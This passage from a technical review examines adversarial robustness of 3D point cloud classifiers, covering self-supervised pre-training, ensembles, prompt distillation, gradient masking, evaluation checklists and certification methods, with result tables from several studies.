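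They also trained the networks on a mixture of shifted, added and dropped points, but the results for the newer designs, PCT, CurveNet and GDANet, are hard to use. Most of these figures are almost the same as those for IF-Defense, a method that cleans the input instead of changing the training. This suggests a mix-up in the table.

*3D-ANC* (2025) plots the features that PointNet computes for clean objects and finds that those of different classes overlap heavily. Adversarial training separates the classes somewhat, but much of the overlap remains. If objects of two classes lie close together before an attack, a small perturbation is enough to move one across the decision boundary. The evidence is visual and doesn't measure how much of the lost robust accuracy the overlap causes.

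State-space models such as Mamba are a newer alternative to attention. They process their input as a sequence and update a running summary at each element, which lets them connect distant points with little computation. A point cloud has no natural order, so these networks must first arrange the points in a sequence. *PointDGMamba* (2024), which adapts such a network to unfamiliar kinds of point clouds, reports that this step tends to disrupt the object's structure and can introduce noise.

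There seem to be no published tests of adversarial training on point cloud state-space models. Because these models need the points in order, they would probably face a problem similar to that of farthest point sampling. A small shift can change a point's place in the sequence, which changes the state passed to every later point, but the gradient does not capture this reordering.

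## Pre-training and ensembles that raise robust accuracy

Adversarial training normally starts from random weights. Self-supervised learning can supply better ones by first training the network on a task whose labels a program generates from the objects themselves. In 2021, Sun, Cao and colleagues combined such tasks with adversarial training, using the adapted versions of PointNet, DGCNN and PCT described above. The networks learned the self-supervised task either before classification (pre-training) or at the same time (joint training).

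### The self-supervised tasks

**Rotation prediction** turns an object to one of 6 or 18 preset orientations, and the network has to identify which one.

The **3D jigsaw** task cuts the space around an object into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffles them, along with the points inside. The network predicts where each point's cube was originally. A piece of a chair leg may end up where the backrest was, so the network has to recognise the piece from its shape.

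Autoencoding compresses the point cloud into a single vector and rebuilds the cloud from it. The loss is the Chamfer distance between the original and rebuilt clouds.

All three tasks train the backbone, the layers that compute the object's features. Each task also has its own output layers, called a head.

### Pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning

The pre-training scheme works as follows:

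1. Generate a self-supervised input and its label from each training object, such as a shuffled cloud and the original cube of each point.
2. Train the backbone and the task head for 250 epochs. This stage can use standard training or adversarial training, in which PGD perturbs the input to raise the task's loss.
3. Discard the task head, keep the backbone and attach a classification head.
4. Train the whole network adversarially on the class labels for another 250 epochs.

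The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-200, after adversarial training or fine-tuning with PGD-7. The L∞ budget was 0.05 throughout, and each cloud had 1,024 points. Each figure in the last three columns is the best result for that method.

| Dataset | Network | Adversarial training only | Pre-training | Joint training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 37.9% | 52.1% | 46.7% | 53.5% |
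| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 62.0% | 67.4% | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 49.1% | 51.3% | 49.2% | 57.9% |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 23.7% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 30.9% | 41.3% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| ScanObjectNN | PCT | 20.5% | 28.7% | 20.8% | 28.9% |

The pre-training column shows whichever of 14 variants scored best on the test objects, which overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all 14, the gain on ModelNet40 was 10.7 percentage points for PointNet, 1.7 for DGCNN and 1.4 for PCT. PointNet gained at least four points from every variant. DGCNN's gain came mostly from the four jigsaw variants, which averaged about 66%, while the other ten averaged 62.7%, barely above the baseline.

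Sun, Cao and colleagues argue that the jigsaw works best because the network has to both recognise displaced local pieces and work out how they fit together, whereas rotation prediction and autoencoding depend mainly on the overall shape.

Adversarial pre-training roughly doubles the computation needed for training, while standard pre-training adds only about an eighth, because it needs one forward-backward pass per object instead of eight. On ModelNet40, standard pre-training was almost as good, with a best jigsaw result for PointNet of 50.9%, compared with 52.1% for adversarial pre-training. On ScanObjectNN, adversarial pre-training brought larger gains for the other two networks, raising DGCNN's best jigsaw result from 35.3% to 41.3% and PCT's best rotation result from 20.6% to 28.7%.

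Pre-training also helped when Sun, Cao and colleagues trained and tested with other types of attack. On ScanObjectNN, jigsaw pre-training raised DGCNN's robust accuracy from 77.1% to 80.7% against an attack that drops 100 points, and from 63.5% to 68.2% against one that adds 100 points within an L∞ budget of 0.05.

The gains for DGCNN and PCT are less certain than they appear in the table. Versions of both networks with the same PGD scores as the best pre-trained ones failed almost completely in the black-box tests in the previous section. Pre-training may have made their gradients less useful to the attacker instead of making the networks more robust. PointNet did much better in those tests, so its gain is the most credible of the three.

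### Joint training

Joint training adds the self-supervised loss to the adversarial one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L_{\text{class}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda L_{\text{task}}(\theta,x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Here xₜ is the rotated or shuffled cloud, or the unchanged cloud for autoencoding, and yₜ is its self-generated label. Sun, Cao and colleagues set λ to 1. The attack perturbs the cloud used for classification but not xₜ. Because the two kinds of cloud differ so much, the network uses separate normalisation statistics for each.

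On ModelNet40, every joint task raised PointNet's robust accuracy, but none changed DGCNN's by more than 1.3 points. PCT lost 4.8 to 8.2 points with rotation prediction or the jigsaw, and stayed within half a point of its baseline with autoencoding. On ScanObjectNN, joint training raised DGCNN's robust accuracy by up to 8 points and left PCT's almost unchanged.

### Do changed coordinates explain the loss?

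Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the weak results to the form of the input. Rotating or cutting up an image moves its pixels but keeps their colour values, so many local features survive. In a point cloud, the coordinates are the input values, so the same operations change them. A quarter turn about the vertical axis changes the point (0.30, −0.12, 0.75) to (0.12, 0.30, 0.75), and a jigsaw with 27 cubes can shift a coordinate by 1.33, about 27 times the attacker's budget. The network therefore has to learn from two very different sets of coordinates at once. Sun, Cao and colleagues add that attention makes this harder for PCT because it lets each point affect all the others.

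The autoencoding results support this explanation, because that task leaves the coordinates unchanged and did not harm PCT. Other results fit less well. PointNet relies entirely on raw coordinates, yet the joint jigsaw raised its robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by up to 8.8 points. The tasks also change the coordinates just as much on ScanObjectNN, where DGCNN benefited. Changed coordinates may be part of the problem, but they cannot be enough on their own to cause a loss.

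Several experiments could test the explanation:

- **Smaller rotations.** Train PCT jointly on rotations of 5, 20 and 90 degrees. If changed coordinates cause the loss, it should grow with the angle.
- **Relative positions only.** Give the network the differences between neighbouring points but not their coordinates. Moving a jigsaw cube would then leave most of the input unchanged, and the harm should shrink.
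- **An image task that changes pixel values.** Train an image classifier jointly to predict how far a program has shifted the colours. The explanation predicts that this task would help less than predicting rotations.

### The same schemes on images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network jointly to classify CIFAR-10 images and to predict rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Adding rotation prediction raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% under PGD-20 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. A 100-step attack gave the same robust accuracies. The gain was 1.2 points when they added rotation prediction to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training.

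The image and point cloud methods differ in more than their data. Hendrycks and colleagues computed the rotation loss on attacked images and gave it a weight of 0.5, whereas Sun, Cao and colleagues computed it on unperturbed clouds and gave it a weight of 1. Anyone testing the coordinate explanation should first repeat the point cloud experiments with the image settings.

Training on rotated images can lower accuracy even though rotation leaves pixel values unchanged. In a separate test with standard training, Hendrycks and colleagues added rotated images to the training data without asking the network to predict the angle, and average accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage fell from 72.3% to 63.7%. When the network also had to predict the angle, accuracy was 76.9%. The benefit therefore came from the prediction task, not from seeing rotated images.

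The closest image study on pre-training is *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Adversarial training alone reached 47.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 training, PGD-20 testing and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarial pre-training raised this to 51.1% using Selfie, a task in which the network picks the right patch to fill a gap in an image. Fine-tuning also needed 50 epochs instead of 99. Standard pre-training did about as well as adversarial pre-training, as it did on ModelNet40, reaching between 50.4% and 51.0% depending on the task.

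Chen and colleagues also compared pre-training on rotations with the joint method of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pre-training gave 2.0 points more clean accuracy but 0.7 points less robust accuracy against PGD at the same budget. It did better against all 12 attacks that were not used to train either network. The two methods therefore perform similarly on images, while pre-training does clearly better on ModelNet40.

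The jigsaw was the best pre-training task for point clouds, but on images it was the weakest of the three adversarial pre-training tasks that Chen and colleagues tested. In the image version, the network predicts a single answer, the order of the pieces, whereas in the 3D version it predicts where every point came from. The 3D version therefore provides a much more detailed training signal, so the different rankings may reflect the design of the task as much as the type of data.

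### Ensembles

Sun, Cao and colleagues also combined three fine-tuned networks, one pre-trained on each task. The ensemble takes either the mean or the maximum of their scores for each class. Suppose the networks give an attacked chair scores of 2, 5 and 4 for "chair" and 3, 3 and 2.5 for "table". The first network misclassifies it, but the mean scores are 3.7 for "chair" and 2.8 for "table", so an ensemble using the mean still classifies it correctly.

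An ensemble helps if a perturbation that fools one network often fails on the others, because the attacker must then find one that fools the combination. In transfer tests on ModelNet40, perturbations made for one network left the others at least about 10 percentage points more accurate than that network. The ensemble results come from PGD-200 attacks on the combined network, so the attacker could use its members' gradients.

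Most of the improvement over plain adversarial training came from pre-training. On ModelNet40, the best ensemble beat the best single pre-trained network by 1.4 points of robust accuracy for PointNet, 2.0 for DGCNN and 6.6 for PCT. The best PointNet and DGCNN ensembles took the maximum of their networks' outputs for each class. This sends the gradient for each class through only one network, which could weaken the attack. With the mean instead, the PointNet ensemble reached 52.5%, 0.4 points above the single network.

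It is unclear how much the different tasks contribute. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that perturbations were also about 10 points less effective when transferred between networks trained on the same task from different random seeds. An ensemble of same-task networks might therefore do as well as one that mixes tasks, and comparing the two would show whether the variety of tasks matters. Either ensemble, with three networks, takes about three times as much computation as a single network to classify an object.

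Chen and colleagues found a similar gain on CIFAR-10. Averaging three networks pre-trained on different tasks gave 54.6% robust accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the best single network, under PGD-20 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

### Contrastive pre-training with PointACL

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same object and different features to different objects. *PointACL* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2022) made this process adversarial. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the object's features most, because without class labels it cannot raise a classification loss. Training then makes the features of the clean and perturbed clouds more similar. The method also uses a reduced cloud that keeps the points where the surface direction changes most, such as those near edges.

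After pre-training a PointNet, they froze the backbone and trained only a linear classification layer on clean objects. They kept the backbone fixed because Chen and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning of all weights erased the robustness gained in pre-training, leaving 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD-20 attack with a budget of 8/255.

Huang, An and colleagues tested PointACL on ModelNet40 with a seven-step attack and an L∞ budget of 0.01. It reached 27.5% robust accuracy, compared with 4.0% for ordinary contrastive pre-training and 10.3% for the best earlier adversarial version. Most of the advantage came from attacking the features that the classifier later uses, whereas earlier methods attacked the output of an extra module that is removed after pre-training. In tests without the reduced cloud, attacking that module's output instead lowered PointACL's robust accuracy from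 24.3% to 8.7%.

This attack is much weaker than the one Sun, Cao and colleagues used. It takes 7 steps instead of 200, and its budget is a fifth as large, or at most about a third after adjusting for scaling to a sphere instead of a cube. Under the same weak attack, a PointNet with ordinary supervised adversarial training kept 44.5% accuracy, and its clean accuracy was also higher, at 82.5% against 80.7%. Supervised adversarial training does better when labels are available, so PointACL is mainly useful when they are unavailable during pre-training.

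### Large pre-trained models

Newer 3D models often build on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They can classify a cloud by comparing its features with those of class names, even without training on the dataset it comes from. Pre-training at this scale doesn't make a model robust by itself. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, January 2026) showed that small perturbations can badly distort how the models PointLLM and GPT4Point describe an object, although making them give a particular description was harder.

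The pre-training task can help, however. Luo, Qu and Gao (2024), in *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising*, trained a 3D encoder to reproduce CLIP's features while removing noise from point clouds. Even without adversarial training, the encoder was more accurate under attack than similar encoders. Their 50-step PGD attack pushed each object towards the second most likely class, which is harder than pushing it towards any wrong class. The encoder also takes random noise as an input, so a thorough test would average the attack's gradients over many noise samples.

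Prompt tuning adapts a large model with less computation by freezing it and training only a few extra input vectors, called prompts. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, used ten prompts for the point encoder and three for the text encoder. The prompts are trained to match the features of three teachers: an image model given depth pictures of the object, a text model and a stronger 3D model. The image teacher is useful because perturbations designed for a 3D network often lose their effect in a depth picture. The method ignores a teacher's features for any object whose true class is not among that teacher's top predictions. The teachers are used only during training, so they don't slow down classification.

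Gu and colleagues tested eight attacks that have full access to the model and shift, add or drop points. The table shows the results on ModelNet40 with 1,024 points. The attacks use the default settings of an earlier benchmark, and the paper doesn't state their budgets or numbers of steps, except that Drop-200 removes 200 points.

| Test | Undefended | Adversarial training | Prompt distillation |
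|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.0% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Perturb (shifts points) | 0.0% | 68.2% | 80.8% |
| KNN (shifts points) | 51.9% | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| ADD-CD (adds points) | 0.0% | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| ADD-HD (adds points) | 0.0% | 56.8% | 68.3% |
| AOF (shifts points) | 0.0% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| Drop-200 (drops points) | 53.0% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| AdvPC (shifts points) | 0.0% | 32.6% | 40.0% |
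| Average of the attacks | 21.1% | 65.9% | 72.6% |

The PGD attack was evidently weak, since the undefended model lost only seven percentage points of accuracy. The 89.1% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a strong PGD attack, and AdvPC is a harder test of the method. On ScanObjectNN, prompt distillation also had higher average accuracy under attack, 67.4% against 64.2% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower.

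The adversarial training baseline may be weaker than full adversarial fine-tuning. It adds 40,960 parameters on ModelNet40 and 15,360 on ScanObjectNN, exactly 1,024 per class on both, which suggests a linear classification layer on top of the pre-trained model. It is unclear whether training also changed the layers below. If it did not, the comparison shows only that prompts beat an adversarially trained output layer.

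Prompt distillation also uses adversarial examples, because Gu and colleagues train the prompts on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds. It is efficient because it updates far fewer weights and adds no parameters for classification. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (July 2026) also trains prompts on a frozen 3D model. It adds a small filter that cleans the features and a step that selects the points with the least influence.

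No one appears to have adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a large pre-trained 3D model and tested it with PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. The evidence on robust fine-tuning is much broader for images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 training configurations built on 40 pre-trained architectures. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best, even though attention-based models and robust pre-training have become more popular.

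## Testing whether the robustness is real

When PGD fails to make the network misclassify an object, either no perturbation within the budget would do so or PGD did not find one. Both cases count as correct classifications in robust accuracy. Gradient masking makes the second case common, because the network is still vulnerable but does not give the attack useful gradients.

A sound evaluation therefore attacks the same network in several ways, roughly in the order below. These attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, but each can show that its reported robust accuracy is too high.

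### Fixing the conditions

The norm, ε, normalisation and number of points have to stay the same for every network and attack. The tester should also sample the points once and save the clouds. If the program draws 1,024 new points from the CAD model for each run, two attacks will be tested on slightly different clouds.

A network with standard training serves as a control. It should lose nearly all its accuracy under attack, and if it doesn't, the attack is too weak or the budget too small to test a defence. On ScanObjectNN, Gu and colleagues' undefended model kept 26.0% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under Perturb, another attack that shifts points, so their PGD attack was too weak there, as it was on ModelNet40.

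### More steps, and steps of a useful size

The test attack should take many more steps than the training attack, because a network can learn to resist a short attack and still fail against a longer one. In 2020, Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained with PGD-7 and tested with PGD-200. They also ran six other attacks on PointNet. The table gives the accuracies for three of their pooling operations on ModelNet40 at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

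| Attack | Max pooling | Median pooling | DeepSym |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 72.8% | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| BIM, 200 steps | 24.3% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| MIM, 200 steps | 23.5% | 14.5% | 55.4% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 16.1% | 7.5% | 33.6% |
| SPSA, black-box | 69.2% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| NES, black-box | 67.1% | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| Evolution, black-box | 53.4% | 57.8% | 73.1% |

BIM, the basic iterative method, starts from the clean cloud, and MIM adds momentum by carrying over part of the earlier gradients. With max pooling, accuracy fell from 72.8% under one-step FGSM to 24.3% under BIM. Testing with FGSM alone would have ranked DeepSym last of the three, although it came first under every other attack.

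Attacks with the same number of steps can differ in strength. BIM and PGD both took 200 steps, but DeepSym kept 52.5% accuracy under BIM and 33.6% under PGD. BIM divided the budget by the number of steps, so each step moved a coordinate by only 0.00025, and a coordinate could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changed sign. PGD used steps of 0.005 and a random start.

Plotting accuracy after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps helps show whether the attack has run long enough. The curve should level off, but with median pooling it had not done so even at 1,000 steps. Another warning sign is a one-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step attack with the same budget, which suggests that the gradients misdirect the longer search.

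### Restarts, a second loss and AutoAttack

PGD can get stuck, so the tester should run it from several random positions and count an object as robust only if every run fails. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a harmful perturbation for an object, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of finding one. A clear drop in accuracy with each added restart means single runs are missing perturbations.

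In 2021, Sun, Cao and colleagues averaged their additional attack tests over five random seeds, which shows the typical result of one run. Taking the worst result for each object across the five runs would have given the same or lower accuracy.

The loss can also hide perturbations. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, and rounding can erase what remains of its gradient. A margin loss avoids this by using the raw class scores z:

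$$M = z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

The attack lowers M, the score of the true class y minus the highest score among the other classes, until M becomes negative. If accuracy is much lower when the attack uses M as its loss instead of cross-entropy, saturated gradients made the original test too weak.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced for images in 2020, automates much of this work. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest misclassified input, and Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches of an image. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail to make it misclassify that image.

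Point cloud papers use the name AutoAttack more loosely. Sun, Cao and colleagues and Sun, Nie and colleagues both use it to mean A-PGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. A-PGD is still a useful test, since it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained PointNet more than PGD did at the same budget. But it leaves out AutoAttack's black-box attack, which doesn't need gradients. That attack perturbs square patches of an image, which have no direct equivalent in an unordered set of points, so testers have to add a different black-box attack themselves.

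### Black-box attacks

A black-box attack that does more damage than PGD at the same budget is a sign of gradient masking.

All three PointNets in the table pass this check, because PGD lowers their accuracy more than any of the black-box attacks does. But the black-box attacks may have done worse only because they had too few queries. Each had 2,000 per object, fewer than the 3,072 coordinates it had to perturb.

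Other checks had missed the masking on DGCNN. In 2021, the best pre-trained DGCNN had the highest robust accuracy of the three networks under A-PGD. Perturbations made for copies of the network trained with other random seeds did less damage than direct attacks, which Sun, Cao and colleagues took to confirm that its robustness was real. The black-box attacks that exposed the masking came a year later. In *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, the conference version of *PointDP*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this masking a major limitation of adversarial training on point clouds.

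Sun, Nie and colleagues propose PointDP as an alternative, and it should face the same test. PointDP adds noise to a point cloud and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data. Their adaptive PGD attack, which approximates the gradient through this cleaning step, reduced the accuracy of DGCNN with PointDP to 79.2% on ModelNet40 under an L∞ budget of 0.05. Nattack, which does not use the model's gradients, reduced it to 74.4%. This gap suggests gradient masking, and they concede that PointDP depends on it. They argue that the repeated randomness makes the masking hard to overcome, but their tests cannot rule out a stronger attack.

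### Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero

A large enough ε must defeat any classifier. For clouds in the [−1, 1] cube, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker move every point to the origin. All objects then become identical, and accuracy cannot exceed the share of the largest class. Higher accuracy at that budget proves that the attack is failing.

The problem can show up even at smaller budgets, because robust accuracy should keep falling as ε grows. Under 50-step PGD on ModelNet40 with the usual cross-entropy loss, the defence GvG-PointNet++ had accuracies of 25.2%, 16.9% and 15.4% at whole-cloud L2 budgets of 4.43, 8.87 and 17.7 for 1,024 points. The last doubling of the budget lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, which is suspicious because a budget of 17.7 is enough to move every point by 0.55. With a loss tailored to the defence, the same attack reduced accuracy to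 almost zero at that budget.

### How DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ failed

DUP-Net, from 2019, cleans a cloud before classifying it. It deletes any point whose average distance to its two nearest neighbours is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the cloud's mean. A network then adds points until the cloud has 2,048.

The original evaluation of DUP-Net used C&W perturbations designed for PointNet alone, which didn't account for DUP-Net's cleaning step. When Sun, Koenig and colleagues repeated the evaluation on ModelNet40, these perturbations reduced PointNet's accuracy to 0.0%, but DUP-Net's accuracy only fell from 86.3% on clean data to 84.5%.

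Deleting points has no useful gradient, but for any given cloud it amounts to a mask that keeps some points and discards others. Sun, Koenig and colleagues applied the current mask at each step and passed the gradient back through the remaining points. The results changed as the attack covered more of the defence:

| C&W attack designed for | DUP-Net's accuracy | Average whole-cloud L2 length |
|---|---|---|
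| PointNet alone | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the network that adds points | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| The whole defence | 0.0% | 1.62 |

These attacks had no fixed budget, and the last one needed about twice the perturbation. Even so, PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 left DUP-Net with 0.8% accuracy. C&W attacks minimize the perturbation, which makes it easy for a cleaning step to undo, so an attack that uses its whole budget is a harder test.

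GvG-PointNet++, from 2020, builds its defence into the classifier. The network predicts the object's centre from each local group of points and discards the group's features if the prediction misses by more than a set distance. This masking blocks the gradient of the classification loss, so the original PGD attack had little information about which features to change.

The adaptive attack targeted the centre predictions instead. When enough of them were wrong, the network discarded useful features and had too few left to classify the object. At an L∞ budget of 0.05, PGD-200 with the classification loss left 5.4% accuracy on ModelNet40, and the adaptive attack's loss reduced this to 0.0%.

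### The same history on images

Image researchers faced this problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Several of the checks above come from that paper, including the comparisons with one-step and black-box attacks.

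Sun, Koenig and colleagues note that DUP-Net resembles ME-Net, an image defence that adaptive attacks had recently broken, and compare GvG-PointNet++ with MagNet, an early detector of adversarial images. The point cloud defences failed for reasons already known from images. However, the 2018 review found no signs of gradient masking in adversarial training on images, whereas adversarial training on DGCNN did show signs of it.

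Image researchers responded by standardising their tests. RobustBench, a public ranking started in 2020, fixes the dataset, norm and budget and runs AutoAttack on every entry. Its best-known leaderboard uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench excludes most defences that AutoAttack does not test reliably, such as those with random components, and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

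### Scattered protocols for point clouds

Point cloud researchers have no equivalent that everyone uses. The protocols differ even in what they count as the final result:

| Source | Attacker's access | Limit on shifted points | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Full | L∞ 0.05 | Accuracy under PGD-200 |
| Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Full, with black-box checks | L∞ 0.05 or L2 1.25 | Accuracy under each attack |
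| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Substitute network only | L∞ 0.16 | Average over eleven attacks |
| Gu and colleagues, 2025 | Full | Not stated | Average over eight attacks |

The 2023 benchmark by Ji and colleagues comes closest to a common standard, with public code and rankings of both attacks and defences. Under its rules, the attacker doesn't know the victim model's weights or defence, so it must craft every perturbation on a substitute PointNet. They argue that real attackers seldom have access to the model, which is a fair reason to measure transfer attacks.

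However, these rules cannot show what an informed attacker could do. The perturbations that DUP-Net survived also came from an attacker who ignored the defence. Many attacks transfer so poorly that they are weak tests of robustness. With full access, Perturb reduced the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' undefended model to 0.0%, but in the benchmark it succeeded only 12.5% of the time on average. On ModelNet40, an undefended DGCNN had 89.4% accuracy on clean objects, 88.7% under Perturb and 19.0% under the transferred PGD attack.

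Averaging accuracy across attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. On ModelNet40, the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' prompt distillation under AdvPC is little more than half its average across attacks, and an attacker can choose AdvPC. Even the lowest accuracy under a single attack may overstate robustness, because different attacks can succeed on different objects. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, trying both on every object may leave as little as 20%.

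Papers that use the same number of attacks may not use the same ones. In April 2026, Jung and colleagues tested their defence with eleven attacks, nine of which appear to match those of Ji and colleagues. One of the other two adds clusters of points, a method Ji and colleagues had excluded as too conspicuous. Jung and colleagues also used three of the eleven (KNN, HiT and Drop) to train the defence, so an average over all eleven mixes attacks used in training with new ones.

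### What 128 objects can show

Strong attacks are slow, particularly against defences that run a diffusion model for every query. Sun, Nie and colleagues therefore tested PointDP against adaptive and black-box attacks on a fixed random subset of 128 of ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects.

For an accuracy p measured on N randomly chosen objects, the standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

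At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points for 128 objects and 1.0 point for 2,468. The 95% margins of error are ±8.7 and ±2.0 points. With 40 classes, the smaller sample has about three objects per class.

PointDP's 4.8-point gap in accuracy between adaptive PGD and Nattack on DGCNN is about six objects out of 128, so it could be chance. The adversarially trained DGCNN's accuracy falls about 60 points from PGD to SPSA, which is far too much to be chance, even if the SPSA figure came from a similarly small subset.

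A small sample is better for showing that a defence fails than for ranking several defences. Sun, Koenig and colleagues used 250 objects for their C&W attacks on DUP-Net, but when all 250 attacks succeed, the defence has clearly failed. A two-point lead over another defence would mean little with a sample of that size. Testing both defences on the same objects reduces the uncertainty, provided the paper reports how many objects gave different results.

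### What certification adds

An attack gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while certification gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. Such a verifier starts with each coordinate's possible range and computes bounds on the outputs of every layer. It replaces nonlinear operations such as ReLU and max pooling with simpler bounds that contain every possible output. It certifies an object if the true class still has the highest score in the worst case. If the bounds are loose, the verifier may fail to certify a robust object, but it will not certify a vulnerable one. In 2022, 3DVerifier extended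 the approach to PointNets with T-Nets, whose matrix multiplications need their own bounds.

The tested networks are small. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) presents MaxLin, a verifier with tighter bounds for max pooling. For a PointNet with standard training and only 16 points per object, both MaxLin and 3DCertify certified 74.03% on ModelNet40 under an L∞ limit on every point. MaxLin took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 18.2 for 3DCertify. The test used 100 objects, but 74.03% matches 57 out of 77, so the figure seems to cover only objects that the network classified correctly. If so, the share of all 100 is 57%.

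**Randomised smoothing** works with networks of any size. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, describe the resulting guarantee for point clouds. If the network gives the winning class with probability p, no perturbation with a whole-cloud L2 length below r can change the answer:

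$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the program estimates a lower limit for p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. With σ = 0.05 and p = 0.99, r is 0.116. For 1,024 points, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 2.77, about 24 times r, so the certificate covers only a small part of the usual attack budget.

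Schuchardt and Günnemann enlarge the guaranteed region for networks whose output doesn't depend on an object's position or orientation. If the output doesn't depend on position, the part of a perturbation that moves the whole object doesn't count. For example, shifting all 1,024 points by 0.05 in the same direction has an L2 length of 1.6, but it can't change the network's prediction.

The most recent certified Lp result appears to be FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025). FreqCert links neighbouring points into a graph and uses it to separate broad shape from fine detail, much as a Fourier transform separates low notes from high ones. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each favouring a different frequency range, classifies each group, and takes a majority vote. The paper reports certified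 accuracy on ModelNet40 for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 0.12, measured over the whole cloud.

The proof doesn't support this result. According to the proof, a small perturbation leaves most points in the same groups, so those groups' votes stay the same. But the points inside the groups have moved, so the classifier receives new coordinates and may give a different answer. The final formula also contradicts the proof's limit for a single point. A factor of √128 is in the numerator instead of the denominator, and this, together with a change in the constant, makes the radius 64 times too large. Correcting this error alone would reduce the radius from 0.12 to about 0.002.

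Zhou and colleagues also report that randomised smoothing certifies nothing beyond 0.02, but they used σ = 0.5. Noise of that size moves a point by 0.8 on average, which destroys most objects in a cube with edge length 2. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about smoothing with less noise.

Another kind of certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of points. PointGuard (2021) classifies many random subsets of the cloud and takes a majority vote. PointCert (2023) gives a deterministic guarantee and reports higher certified accuracy than PointGuard. As an example of how voting helps, suppose a cloud is split into 400 separate groups, and a classifier labels 250 of them "chair" and 150 "table". If each added point enters only one group, it can change at most one vote and narrow the lead by at most two. Up to 49 added points therefore cannot change the result, wherever the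 attacker puts them.

This guarantee doesn't help against the perturbations used in most adversarial training. An L∞ attack can move all 1,024 points at once, so it can affect every group even when the shifts are small.

### Checklist for reading a paper

- **Budget.** Look for the norm, ε, normalisation and number of points. An L2 limit should say whether it applies to each point or to the whole cloud.
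- **Attack strength.** The paper should give the number of steps, step size, loss and restarts, and show that accuracy levels off as the steps increase.
- **Control.** Check that the same attack defeats a network with standard training.
- **Knowledge of the defence.** The attack should account for every cleaning step, mask and source of randomness.
- **Black-box result.** Compare it with the gradient-based result at the same budget, and note the number of queries.
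- **Large budgets.** Accuracy should fall to zero, or at least to the share of the largest class.
- **Worst case.** Use the lowest accuracy in a table of attacks, not the average, and check which attacks also appeared in training.
- **Sample.** Work out the margin of error from the number of test objects, and check that the researchers did not choose the final network on those same objects.
- **Certificates.** Convert the certified radius into the units of the attack budget, and check that the proof allows for moved coordinates.

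## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs on point clouds

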